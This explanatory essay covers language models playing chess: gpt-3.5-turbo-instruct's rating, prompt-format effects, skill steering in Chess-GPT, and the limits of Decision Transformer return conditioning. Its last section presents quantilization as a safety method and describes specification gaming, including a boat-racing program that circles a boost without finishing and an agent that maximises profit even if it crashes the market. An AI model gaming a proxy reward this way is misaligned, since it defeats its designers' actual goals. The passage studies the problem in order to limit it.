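In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives instead of answering messages as ChatGPT does. Within days, users found that it could play chess. Grant Slatton, one of the first to test it, estimated its rating at around 1800 in a widely shared tweet. Adam Karvonen, who later trained his own chess network, reached the same estimate after having the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4.

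A program gets a move by sending the model the game so far in PGN, the standard text format for chess games, and reading the next move from the model's continuation. A PGN file opens with a header containing details such as the players' names, their ratings and the result. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) used the header of an imaginary draw between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800.

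Carlini saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. He also tried the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles, each time supplying the whole game that led to the position. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 but failed others that he considered trivial.

Carlini stresses that the model predicts game records and does not try to win. He demonstrated this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The best reply is to develop a piece as usual, but the model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies. Humans who face the Bongcloud are often playing for fun and do the same, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura did in a well-known game. The high ratings in the header didn't prevent the bad move, because the model was continuing the kind of game that starts this way.

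### Estimating its rating

*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) measured the model's strength over 439 games against Stockfish, at levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The usual prompt header described a world championship game that Carlsen, rated 2885, won with White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The model scored 142 points, or 32%, against opponents whose average rating was about 1830. This gives it a rating of 1696 if every illegal move counts as a loss.

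The model produced something other than a legal move in 70 of these games, or 16%. In 53 of them it wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model was playing Black in nearly all of these cases, and when Acher checked 48 of them with Stockfish, White had a forced mate or a large advantage in 44, so most of these outputs amount to resignations. In most of the other cases, the model left out the new piece when promoting a pawn or started writing a comment. Only 1.4% of the games contained a move that the position did not allow.

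Acher also gives ratings that leave out all 70 games. These are probably too high, since the model was about to lose most of those games.

| Games against Stockfish | Illegal moves count as losses | Legal games only |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 1696 | 1743 |
| Temperature 0 | 1742 | 1789 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1519 | 1573 |
| Temperature 0, different header | 1752 | 1808 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0 raised the rating by more than 200 points, even among games without illegal moves. This resembles what happened with ChessFormer 1000. It doesn't show that the gain came from removing the human players' errors, because a model that is unsure of the position also gives some probability to moves no strong player would make, and a low temperature removes those too.

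Acher estimates the model's rating at temperature 0 as 1750, give or take about 50 points. The DeepMind researchers who trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations got 1755 for the same model against bots on Lichess. The agreement is partly luck, since the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, but it makes a large error less likely.

Memorised games can't explain this level of play. Acher began another 73 games with ten random moves, which quickly led to positions unlike those in normal games, and the model made an illegal move in only two of the 73. He didn't estimate a rating from these games because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage.

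### Why chat models played worse

In Acher's tests, GPT-4 was available only as a chat model. He told it it was a "professional, top international grand-master chess player" and sent it the moves as a series of messages. It scored 4.5 points in 94 games against Stockfish, for a rating of about 1300, and made illegal moves in 30 of those games. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did worse, making illegal moves in 28 of 30 games.

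Acher concludes that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. But the models he compares may differ in many other ways, including how much chess they were trained on. The completion format isn't enough for good play, because text-davinci-003, an older completion model from OpenAI, made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games.

In November 2024, a pseudonymous blogger called Dynomight drew new attention to the puzzle by testing models from several companies against Stockfish on a very weak setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes how Dynomight used the same prompt to tell each model that it was a chess grandmaster and ask for its next move in standard notation. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's recent chat models. All of them lost badly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which won.

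Illegal moves don't explain most of the losses. According to a passage from Dynomight that a reader quotes on Hackaday, the open models could choose only from legal moves, while OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts to produce one before the program picked a legal move at random. The open models therefore lost by playing legal but bad moves.

Hackaday suggests that the exception did well because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI tunes its chat models to follow instructions too. Acher had also found that prompts with explicit instructions to play chess worked less well than a bare PGN file.

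Dynomight's second study, a week later, changed the prompt and kept the model the same, which makes it a better test of format. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that GPT-4o, a chat model, became almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after extensive changes to its prompt. Two changes helped most:

- **Examples.** The prompt included three sample inputs, each with a legal move as the expected answer. Willison describes the improvement as huge.
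- **Repeating the game.** The prompt asked GPT-4o to write out all the moves so far before adding its own. Dynomight called this "regurgitation".

GPT-4o, with both changes and the white pieces, beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in a game dated 19 November 2024 on Lichess and lost to it in another dated two days later. These results suggest that the models had become close in strength, but two games are far too few to estimate a difference in rating.

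The improvement from repeating the game is better explained by the restored format than by reasoning, since the model writes no analysis of the position. It writes out the game record and then only has to continue it, which is the task it learned in training. The examples probably work in a similar way, because GPT-4o can learn what kind of answer to give from three legal moves, but not much about chess.

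The open models in Dynomight's first study played much worse if the prompt ended in a space. Carlini explains that language models process text in chunks, and that the space before a word usually belongs to the same chunk as the word. A prompt that ends in a space therefore separates the space from the next word, which rarely happens in the training data.

Other evidence points to format. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a response to videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves, had already argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that the chat version of GPT-3.5, after further training on chess under two kinds of prompt, played at very different levels depending on the prompt, so the additional training didn't remove the effect of format.

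A commenter on Dynomight's first post was more optimistic about such training, and interpreted a tweet by an OpenAI employee as showing that 100 examples were enough to bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that is right, chat training had mostly made the model's chess ability harder to use, since 100 examples are too few to teach the game from scratch.

Format can't explain all the differences between models. Rauno points out in *Rauno's Shortform* that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between completion and chat models from other companies, whose completion models also played badly. The most likely reason is that OpenAI trained its models on more or better chess games. A good prompt can bring out ability that a model already has, but most of the other companies' models may have had little chess ability.

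### The suspicion of a hidden chess engine

Some readers thought that a language model could not play this well by itself. One commenter on Dynomight's post offered to bet that OpenAI was cheating by having gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct consult a chess engine. A commenter on Hacker News raised the same possibility in a discussion titled *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. When another user asked for proof, the commenter replied that he had none and that the idea was purely hypothetical.

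The model's behaviour makes it unlikely that a chess engine was choosing its moves. When Carlini gave it puzzle positions reached through legal but absurd sequences of moves, it solved only about half as many as when it received the real games. An engine evaluates the position on the board, so the moves that led there should make almost no difference. An engine also wouldn't answer the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud, leave out the piece when promoting a pawn, or break off a game to write a comment, as the model did.

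The model's strength does not require an engine either. ChessFormer and Karvonen's network have only about 50 million parameters each, and both reached ratings of roughly 1500 from the text of Lichess games alone. A much larger model could plausibly reach 1750 this way if its training data included enough games. Several readers on both websites suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of chess games. That would make the result less surprising, but the model would still be an imitator.

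### OpenAI's 1800 cut-off

Whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outplayed its demonstrators depends on whose games it learned from. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, but Willison points to an appendix in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper, which states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included".

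If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games, its rating of about 1750 is close to that of its weakest demonstrators. The average demonstrator would have to be rated above 1800, so the model would fall short of the average and much further short of the best. AlphaGo's human-trained network also learned from strong players and ended up weaker than they were.

Acher estimates that a player rated 1750 by FIDE is in the top 15% of Lichess blitz players. If a model with that rating had learned from a cross-section of Lichess games, without the cut-off, it would clearly be above the pool average.

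OpenAI's remark about the cut-off covers only GPT-4, so applying it to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference. The remark also gives the 1800 figure without a rating system, and a Lichess rating of 1800 usually means a weaker player than a FIDE rating of 1800. Acher's figure of 1750 depends on estimates of Stockfish's strength. The 50-point gap is therefore too small to show that the model is weaker than every player it learned from. Its training data probably also contained some games from ordinary web pages, where no such cut-off applied.

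The minimum player rating for the chess games in GPT-4's training data is documented, and GPT-4's rating of about 1300 in Acher's chat games is far below it. Dynomight's second study suggests that prompt format can cause much of such a shortfall. Neither result suggests that a language model has surpassed the players in its training data.

### Whether a higher rating in the header selects better players

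Suppose that 90% of the games in an archive are between club players, who find the right move 40% of the time, and 10% are between masters, who find it 70% of the time. A model that imitates the whole archive at temperature 1 finds the right move 43% of the time. If the game's header names two masters, and the model has learned what masters play, the rate rises to 70%.

The header matters less as the game goes on, because the moves also show how strong the players are. Without a header, the model should start with a 10% probability that a game is between masters. Each right move multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After ten right moves in a row, the probability is about 97%, and a header could add very little. Conversely, if a header raises that probability to 99% at the start, each wrong move halves the odds, and after ten wrong moves the probability is about 9%.

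This could explain why Carlini's absurd move sequences halved the model's success with puzzles. The model may have treated the moves as evidence that both players were weak, regardless of the header, and predicted weak moves to match. Carlini also gives a simpler explanation, that the strange moves kept the model from tracking the position correctly. His test can't separate these explanations, since both predict worse play. A more direct test would change the model's internal estimate of the players' skill without changing the game.

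A clean test of the header would change only the ratings or only the names, and keep the model, temperature, opponents and rest of the prompt the same. Carlini says the stated ratings do not matter much, but he did not compare them systematically.

Acher compared the usual header with an altered one, which he used in 99 games. The altered header described a tournament in Rennes between "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612, mixing up the names of real grandmasters. The model's rating was 1752 with this header and 1742 with the usual one, both at temperature 0 and with illegal moves counted as losses. Acher concludes that no header dramatically improves play, though he recommends including one.

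His comparison is too limited to show whether a header can select stronger players. Both headers gave grandmaster ratings, so even a model that took full account of them could have played about equally well with either. The headers also differed in event, names, titles and time control. With only 99 games for the altered header, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 85 points.

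A better test would use headers with ratings of, say, 1200, 1800 and 2800. Measuring a difference to within 50 points would take about 400 games with each header. But if OpenAI's cut-off applies, the model's training data contains few headers with ratings below 1800, so its response to a rating of 1200 would be weak evidence of how it selects among the players in that data.

Acher's results show that the header doesn't make the model play at the stated level. With a header that gave White a rating of 2885, the model played at about 1750. By the Elo formula, a player of that strength would score about one point in 700 games against someone rated 2885. Even if the model is predicting a grandmaster's moves, it may, like the strongest Maia network, fall short because it cannot calculate ahead.

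### Language models at chess in 2026

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out a chain of thought before they answer. In chess, they can use it to list candidate moves, consider the opponent's replies and check that a move is legal. This is a slow and unreliable form of search, but it gives the model a chance to calculate before it moves, rather than only predict the next move of a game.

Telling general-purpose language models to play like grandmasters has not made them strong players so far. Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?* reports that they often lose to decent amateurs and sometimes to complete beginners. It adds that o3 won the chess exhibition at Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models compete against each other. Because o3 faced only other language models there, its win doesn't show how it would do against a club player.

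Tests against engines suggest that a language model told to play like a grandmaster would lose. In a benchmark of more than 50 models, only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and o3, at a low reasoning setting, was rated only 758 against engines. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 45 games against a random opponent in which Acher recorded no illegal output, and it won 44 and drew one. The format probably explains part of the difference. In the newer benchmark, models play through a conversation in which they can ask for the legal moves, and their results vary widely with the form of the conversation and the prompt.

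Illegal moves also remain a problem. By one count from July 2026, the best general-purpose language model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games because of them, and other leading models forfeited up to about a third. Language models trained specifically for chess, such as QUEEN, play far better.

A reasoning model that outplayed every human in its training data would not show what imitation alone can achieve, because developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This lets the models improve by means other than copying human records, much as self-play did for AlphaGo. The training may also include chess problems or games, and developers rarely publish enough detail to rule this out.

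The older models are a better but imperfect test, because OpenAI also adjusted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct using human feedback on its answers. To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers would need a language model trained only to predict text, along with a full record of the chess games it learned from.

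## Setting the skill level inside the model, or asking for a win

Even without a header, a model that reads the whole game can infer the players' skill from their moves. Researchers have tried to control this inference by editing the model's internal estimate of it. They have also trained models on the results of past games, so that a user can ask for a good result.

### Working out who is playing

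Suppose half the games in an archive are by beginners, who blunder on 12% of their moves, and half are by experts, who blunder on 2%. Before the first move, an unknown player has a 7% chance of blundering. If that player then blunders, the probability that they are a beginner rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.12 / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 86%

and the probability that they are an expert falls to 14%. The chance of a blunder on the next move is now 0.86 × 12% + 0.14 × 2%, or 10.6%. A move without a blunder is much weaker evidence, because both kinds of player usually avoid blunders. It takes about 17 clean moves in a row to bring the probabilities back to even.

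Training pushes a network towards the same calculation. Players in this archive who have just blundered do so again 10.6% of the time, so a network that always predicts 7% has a higher loss than one that takes the earlier blunder into account. To reduce that loss, the network's predictions have to change with the earlier moves as if it were estimating skill, though it doesn't need a concept of skill to do this.

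When the network plays, its own moves become part of the evidence of the player's skill. After a blunder it predicts weaker play, so it plays worse. A perfect imitator should do this, since it plays some games like a beginner and others like an expert. But a real network also makes mistakes because of its own limitations, and if one looks like a beginner's blunder, the network may continue like a beginner even in positions it could handle well. One error can therefore lead to others even when every position is familiar. An opponent's blunders can have the same effect, because archives mostly pair players of similar strength.

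### Reading and changing Chess-GPT's estimate of skill

Carlini's puzzles with absurd opening moves could not show whether the model had inferred weak players or lost track of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, separated these explanations better by changing the model's internal estimate of skill while keeping the game's moves the same. He used 8- and 16-layer versions of Chess-GPT, a network he trained on the text of 16 million Lichess games, with no ratings included.

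As the network reads a game, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Using activations from moves 25 to 35, Karvonen chose the weights so that the total would show whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%. Much of the information about skill therefore comes from training.

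The test is easier than it sounds because it leaves out players rated between 1550 and 2050, and most of the games are by players rated between 1550 and 1900. A probe that estimated the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the skill estimate affects the moves, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. He then added a multiple of this skill vector to the network's activations as it played:

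new activations = old activations + α × skill vector

A positive α should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and a negative α those of weaker ones. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters, so he chose values that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

The table gives Chess-GPT's average score against Stockfish's weakest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. Each figure comes from 5,000 games, and draws count as half a win.

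| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop when skill is lowered is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. The gain after random moves is much harder to explain that way. In Elo terms, the random moves cost the larger network about 420 points, and the skill vector restored about 230 of them. Adding the vector doesn't make the positions any more familiar, so a good part of the loss seems to come from the network expecting weak players. In line with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. (That figure needs some caution, since the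 probe learned from human games and could only answer "low" or "high".)

The random moves might also have made the games harder for any strong player to win. In comments posted as karvonenadam, Karvonen reports a test of this in which Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves.

The skill vector doesn't fully restore performance. The remaining shortfall could come from unfamiliar positions or an imprecise vector. Games by strong and weak players also differ in other ways, such as how many pieces are left by move 25, so the vector may encode more than skill.

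Raising skill gained the larger network only about 23 Elo points from the normal starting position. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which probably inflates even this gain. He attributes the small gain to the training data, whose players average 1690, already above the network's ability. The score of 72.3% corresponds to a rating of about 1470. Raising skill helps little if the network can't predict stronger players' moves, and even with the vector, Chess-GPT stayed below its training players' average.

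### Human games compared with Stockfish games

karvonenadam also trained a model only on games by Stockfish, a much stronger player than the human demonstrators, and found it 100 to 200 Elo points stronger than the one trained on human games. This moderate gain is consistent with Chess-GPT's own ability being the main limit.

He gives two reasons to read this gap cautiously. He tested both models against Stockfish, which may favour a model that has seen only Stockfish's games. He had also added to the Stockfish data a small share of games against an opponent that moved at random, hoping to improve the model's play. In those games Stockfish keeps playing well after its opponent's terrible moves, so a blunder by one player is weaker evidence in this data that both are weak. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrators' strength. Even taken at face value, the gain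 is small compared with the difference between Stockfish and an average Lichess player, as it was for the small networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish.

### Training on results, then asking for a good one

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, conditioned a model on results instead of skill. They rewrote each recorded game as a repeating sequence of three items: the points still to come, the current situation and the action taken. In a game of Breakout that ends with 30 points, the first item is 30 at the start and 18 once the player has scored 12. The model learns to predict each action from the items before it. This is still supervised training on recorded actions, without practice at the game, but the records must include points as well as actions.

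To use the model, a person enters a target, such as 100 points, and the program subtracts points from it as the model scores them. The model then predicts what players did in games where they went on to score the points still needed. Researchers call the total reward from some point onwards the "return" and this method "return conditioning". A person can do the same with a chess model by giving it a game header that lists the result as a win for White.

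Asking for success can make a large difference, as it did in a simple test called Key-to-Door, where the player must pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later. The demonstrator acted at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of its attempts, a plain clone succeeded 1.6% of the time, while the Decision Transformer, asked for success, succeeded 94.6% of the time. It far surpassed its only demonstrator because a player's best games can be much better than their average. But a clone trained on only the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%.

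Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on four Atari games. They used 500,000 steps, or 1% of the data from a DQN agent at all stages of its training. In the table, a score of 0 is random play and 100 is a professional human player.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain clone | Clone of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
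| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Cloning only the best games fails here because it leaves too little data. The Decision Transformer can learn how the game works from poor play without repeating it. This advantage disappears with more data. Across eight datasets for simulated robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, compared with 56.7 for a clone of the top 10% of records and 39.5 for a plain clone. Most of the gain over plain cloning on these datasets comes from separating good records from bad ones.

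The Decision Transformer also depends on having the recent past as input. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the current situation, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the earlier actions help it identify which version of the agent it is imitating. This would be the same inference a chess model makes about skill, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

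### One network for 41 Atari games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data covered 4.1 billion steps by DQN agents, from beginners to experts. On a scale where 100% is human level, the network scored 126%, compared with an average of 101% for the agents in its training data. Both figures average only the middle half of the 41 games, to limit the effect of extreme scores. The network also outscored a clone of the same design in 31 of the 41 games. In Seaquest, for example, it averaged 5,174 points and the clone 1,176.

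Nobody chose a target score for each game. The network predicts the probability of each possible return, and Lee and colleagues then shift these probabilities towards higher returns before drawing a target:

adjusted weight of return R = P(R) × e^(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

The formula's constants reflect the range of allowed returns, from −20 to 100. Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance of 10 more points and a 10% chance of 34 more. The formula makes 34 about 7.4 times as likely relative to 10, so the target is 34 points 45% of the time. A return to which the network assigns almost no probability remains unlikely. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) is a later attempt to choose better targets.

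Beating the pool average also took a large network. The version with 40 million parameters averaged 95% over five training runs, slightly below the pool average. Lee and colleagues trained the largest network only once, but its margin of 25 percentage points is five times the standard deviation across the smaller network's runs. Their tests also left out "sticky actions", a setting that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. If the recorded games used this setting, the network played under somewhat easier conditions than its demonstrators.

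### Asking for more than any recorded game scored

The effect of a target follows from Bayes' rule. A perfectly trained model plays each action with probability

P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

The first term on the right is the plain clone. The fraction makes an action more likely if players who chose it reached the requested return more often than others did. If no player reached that return, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the data don't determine what the model should do. A real network still outputs an action, but it has to extrapolate from lower returns.

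Asking for a higher return than any in the training data sometimes works. Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer could extrapolate this way in Seaquest, but it had a lot of room to improve, since its average score in the game was only 2.5% of the professional's.

Lee and colleagues compared the multi-game network's three best attempts at each game with the best score anywhere in its data. The network improved on that score significantly in a number of games. The best score is harder to beat than the best demonstrator's average because it reflects the demonstrators' luckiest games. But beating it doesn't require actions that no demonstrator would choose. An Atari game continues until the player runs out of lives, so a network that avoids one common mistake can survive longer and keep scoring with familiar actions.

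Neither result means that a higher target always brings a higher score. The Decision Transformer's scores matched the targets almost perfectly on some tasks, such as Pong, across the range that Chen and colleagues tested, but less closely on others.

### How a lucky win looks like a good move

Return conditioning can fail badly when the result depends partly on chance. Suppose White is slightly worse in a chess position. Half of the players force a draw, worth half a point. The other half launch an unsound attack, which wins the 20% of the time when the opponent panics and loses otherwise.

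Every recorded win from this position follows the attack. For a model conditioned on a win, the probability of attacking is therefore

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model attacks every time and averages 0.2 points. A plain clone would average 0.35, and a player who always forces the draw would average 0.5. Asking for a win makes the model worse than its pool average because the attack's wins in the data came from opponents' mistakes.

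Here the user could fix the problem by asking for a draw. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that in other cases no request works. In a version of their example, 10% of players choose a move that wins 90% of the time, and the rest choose one that wins 10% of the time. There are no draws. Wins after the good move make up 9% of all games (0.1 × 0.9), and so do wins after the bad move (0.9 × 0.1), so a model conditioned on winning plays each move half the time. It scores 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the clone and 0.9 for always playing the good move. The only other request is for a loss, which makes the model choose the bad move almost every time.

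For a single decision in a game without draws, asking for a win can't do worse than plain cloning. The gain equals the variance of the chosen moves' winning chances divided by their mean, which is never negative. In the example, the gain is 0.0576 / 0.18 = 0.32. If the game allows draws, asking for a win can do worse than cloning, as the drawn position shows.

### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a model trained this way comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

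- **Coverage.** From every starting position, at least a share α of the recorded games achieve exactly the requested return.
- **Little chance.** After any action, the probability that something other than the usual outcome follows is at most ε.
- **Consistent requests.** The target falls by the reward received after each step.

If a game has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the requested return is then at most

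ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With 40 steps, a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step and 10% coverage, the bound is 19.2 out of a possible 40, so the guarantee is only useful when there is almost no chance involved. If there is none, and the model is asked for the best possible return, it plays optimally. But coverage then means that some recorded games already achieved that return.

Chess doesn't meet the second condition. Its rules involve no chance, but the model can't control the opponent's replies, so those replies act like chance. Atari comes much closer to meeting the condition, especially without sticky actions, which helps explain why return conditioning has done well there.

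Even in a game without chance, the score that the model should be asked for can be so rare that no realistic archive contains it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the better room, the right action earns 1 point, and players choose it 10% of the time. In the worse room, the right action earns half a point, and players choose it 50% of the time. One wrong action ends the scoring in either room. Reaching 3 points takes three right actions in the better room, which happens 0.1% of the time, and six in the worse room, which happens 1.6% of the time. Asking for 3 points therefore sends the model to the worse room. In a game of 20 steps, only a request for more than 10 points would send it to the better one, and fewer than one game in 10 billion scores that much.

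A method that estimates the value of each position would assign the better room a higher value, because it can learn from individual steps. For the same reason, it can join a good opening from one game to a good ending from another, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. If one player scores 5 points in the opening and none afterwards, and another does the reverse, no recorded game totals 10, so a model asked for 10 has no example to follow. In their experiments, value-based methods did much better than return conditioning in simulated mazes that require stitching, but return conditioning did well with a small set of good human demonstrations.

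### Repairs that estimate an average result

Most repairs replace the result a player happened to get with an estimate of the average result of their choices. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduces one such method, ESPER, which groups recorded games so that the groups reflect the player's choices but not the luck that followed, and then conditions the model on each group's average return. In the chess position above, all the attacks would fall into one group with an average of 0.2 and the draws into another with 0.5, so asking for the highest average would lead to the draw. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the game responds to actions, and its training can be sensitive to its settings.

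*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) applies return conditioning to driving, where the randomness comes from other cars, and cites several related fixes. One conditions on how much better an action is than the average action, and another uses a separate network to evaluate actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the "central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers two variants designed to address it, QDT and Elastic DT. QDT replaces the recorded returns with values learned by reinforcement learning, while Elastic DT varies how much of the past the model sees, so that it can ignore earlier poor play. New proposals are still appearing, such as *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

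These repairs also make the method less like imitation. When a model uses estimated values to decide which actions to copy, its advantage over the demonstrators no longer comes only from their recorded moves and results.

### Asking for a rating above the training range

Luck affects a rating less than it affects a single result, because a rating averages over many games. If stronger players tend to force the draw in the position above, a model conditioned on a high rating will favour the draw too. But apart from denoising, the model can then play only as well as the players with that rating. To get stronger play, a user would have to request a rating higher than anyone in the data has.

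A chess network can reach the same move in a different way when it is set to predict a stronger player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied positions where the network preferred a fork, a move in which one piece attacks two others, at every requested rating. It measured which layers most affected that choice. The average depth of those layers increased at each of the 18 steps up in requested rating, whether the forking piece was a pawn, knight, bishop or rook. These measurements don't cover how well the network plays, or what would happen at ratings beyond those it was trained on.

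*UniMaia* (2026) offers only an indirect hint about what happens when a user requests a high rating that the model did not see in training. It describes a chess model that users steer with written instructions, built on a network that had already learned to play. The paper interprets its results as a sign that strong play is closer to the original network's default, while lower-rated play needs a larger adjustment. If that is right, the request might produce little more than the network's usual strong play, but this is a guess.

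Instructions can also reduce strength. Badanin measures how many Elo points CHSM8 loses when prompted to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material. A model that follows this prompt literally gives up pieces without a plan and, without search, then loses to an accurate engine. The prompt specifies a style rather than a level of skill, so the measurement doesn't show whether asking for more skill would help.

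No published study appears to have tested a chess model by asking it to play at a rating above its training range. A direct test would be to train a model on games between players rated up to 1500, with their ratings included, and then compare its results when asked for 1500 and for 1800. The model would have to play at the same low temperature in both cases, since otherwise denoising could account for the difference.

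## Quantilization: a set limit on departing from human play

Quantilization sets a limit in advance on how far a model's play can move from that of its demonstrators. Asking the model for a higher rating or a better result doesn't control this distance. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in 2015 and published it in 2016 as *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

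Taylor was less concerned with playing strength than with systems that maximise a flawed score. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a milder case from the boat-racing game Coastrunners. A program got its highest score by circling to hit the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. Researchers call such a score a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer really wants.

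A plain clone ignores the score, so it doesn't have this problem, but it also can't benefit from the score where the score is right. A quantilizer is a compromise between cloning and maximizing the score.

### Drawing from the best fraction of human moves

A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before the score comes into play. In a game, a behavioural clone at temperature 1 can supply the base distribution. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and draws from them in proportion to their base probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses a with probability

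Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

(If the cut-off falls partway through an action, that action gets whatever probability is left.)

Suppose a program estimates the chance of winning after each of five chess moves. The table shows how often humans play each move and how often three quantilizers would.

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Humans (q = 1) | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 or less |
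|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 8% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| E | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every move, so it only imitates. At q = 0.02 or below, it always plays D, the highest-scoring move that any human plays. It never plays E, because E's base probability is zero and zero divided by q is zero. As q approaches 0, a quantilizer therefore plays the highest-scoring move within the support, and it can't exceed the support limit.

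Lowering q shifts a quantilizer towards rarer moves with higher scores, whereas a clone at low temperature would always play A, the most popular move. The quantilizer can therefore correct mistakes that most players share. In the poisoned-pawn position, for example, 35% of players find the right reply, so a 0.35-quantilizer with an accurate score always plays it. But game records alone don't provide that score.

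### The limit on hidden cost

Suppose the program is wrong about move D, and the true chance of winning after it is 10%, not 90%. The program's score for D is then 80 percentage points too high. Humans play D only 2% of the time, so the average overestimate for human play is 1.6 points.

The definition of a quantilizer limits how much this cost can grow. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution:

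Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost of the base distribution) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know which actions have hidden costs, only that the average cost of human play is small.

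| Setting | Average estimate | Average hidden cost | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 55.4% | 1.6 points | 53.8% |
| q = 0.4 | 63.5% | 4.0 points | 59.5% |
| q = 0.1 | 74.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| q = 0.02 | 90.0% | 80.0 points | 10.0% |

In this example the cost grows by a factor of exactly 1/q, because all of it comes from one move that every setting of q keeps. A quantilizer with a moderate q beats the human average, but one that always picks the highest-scoring human move does terribly.

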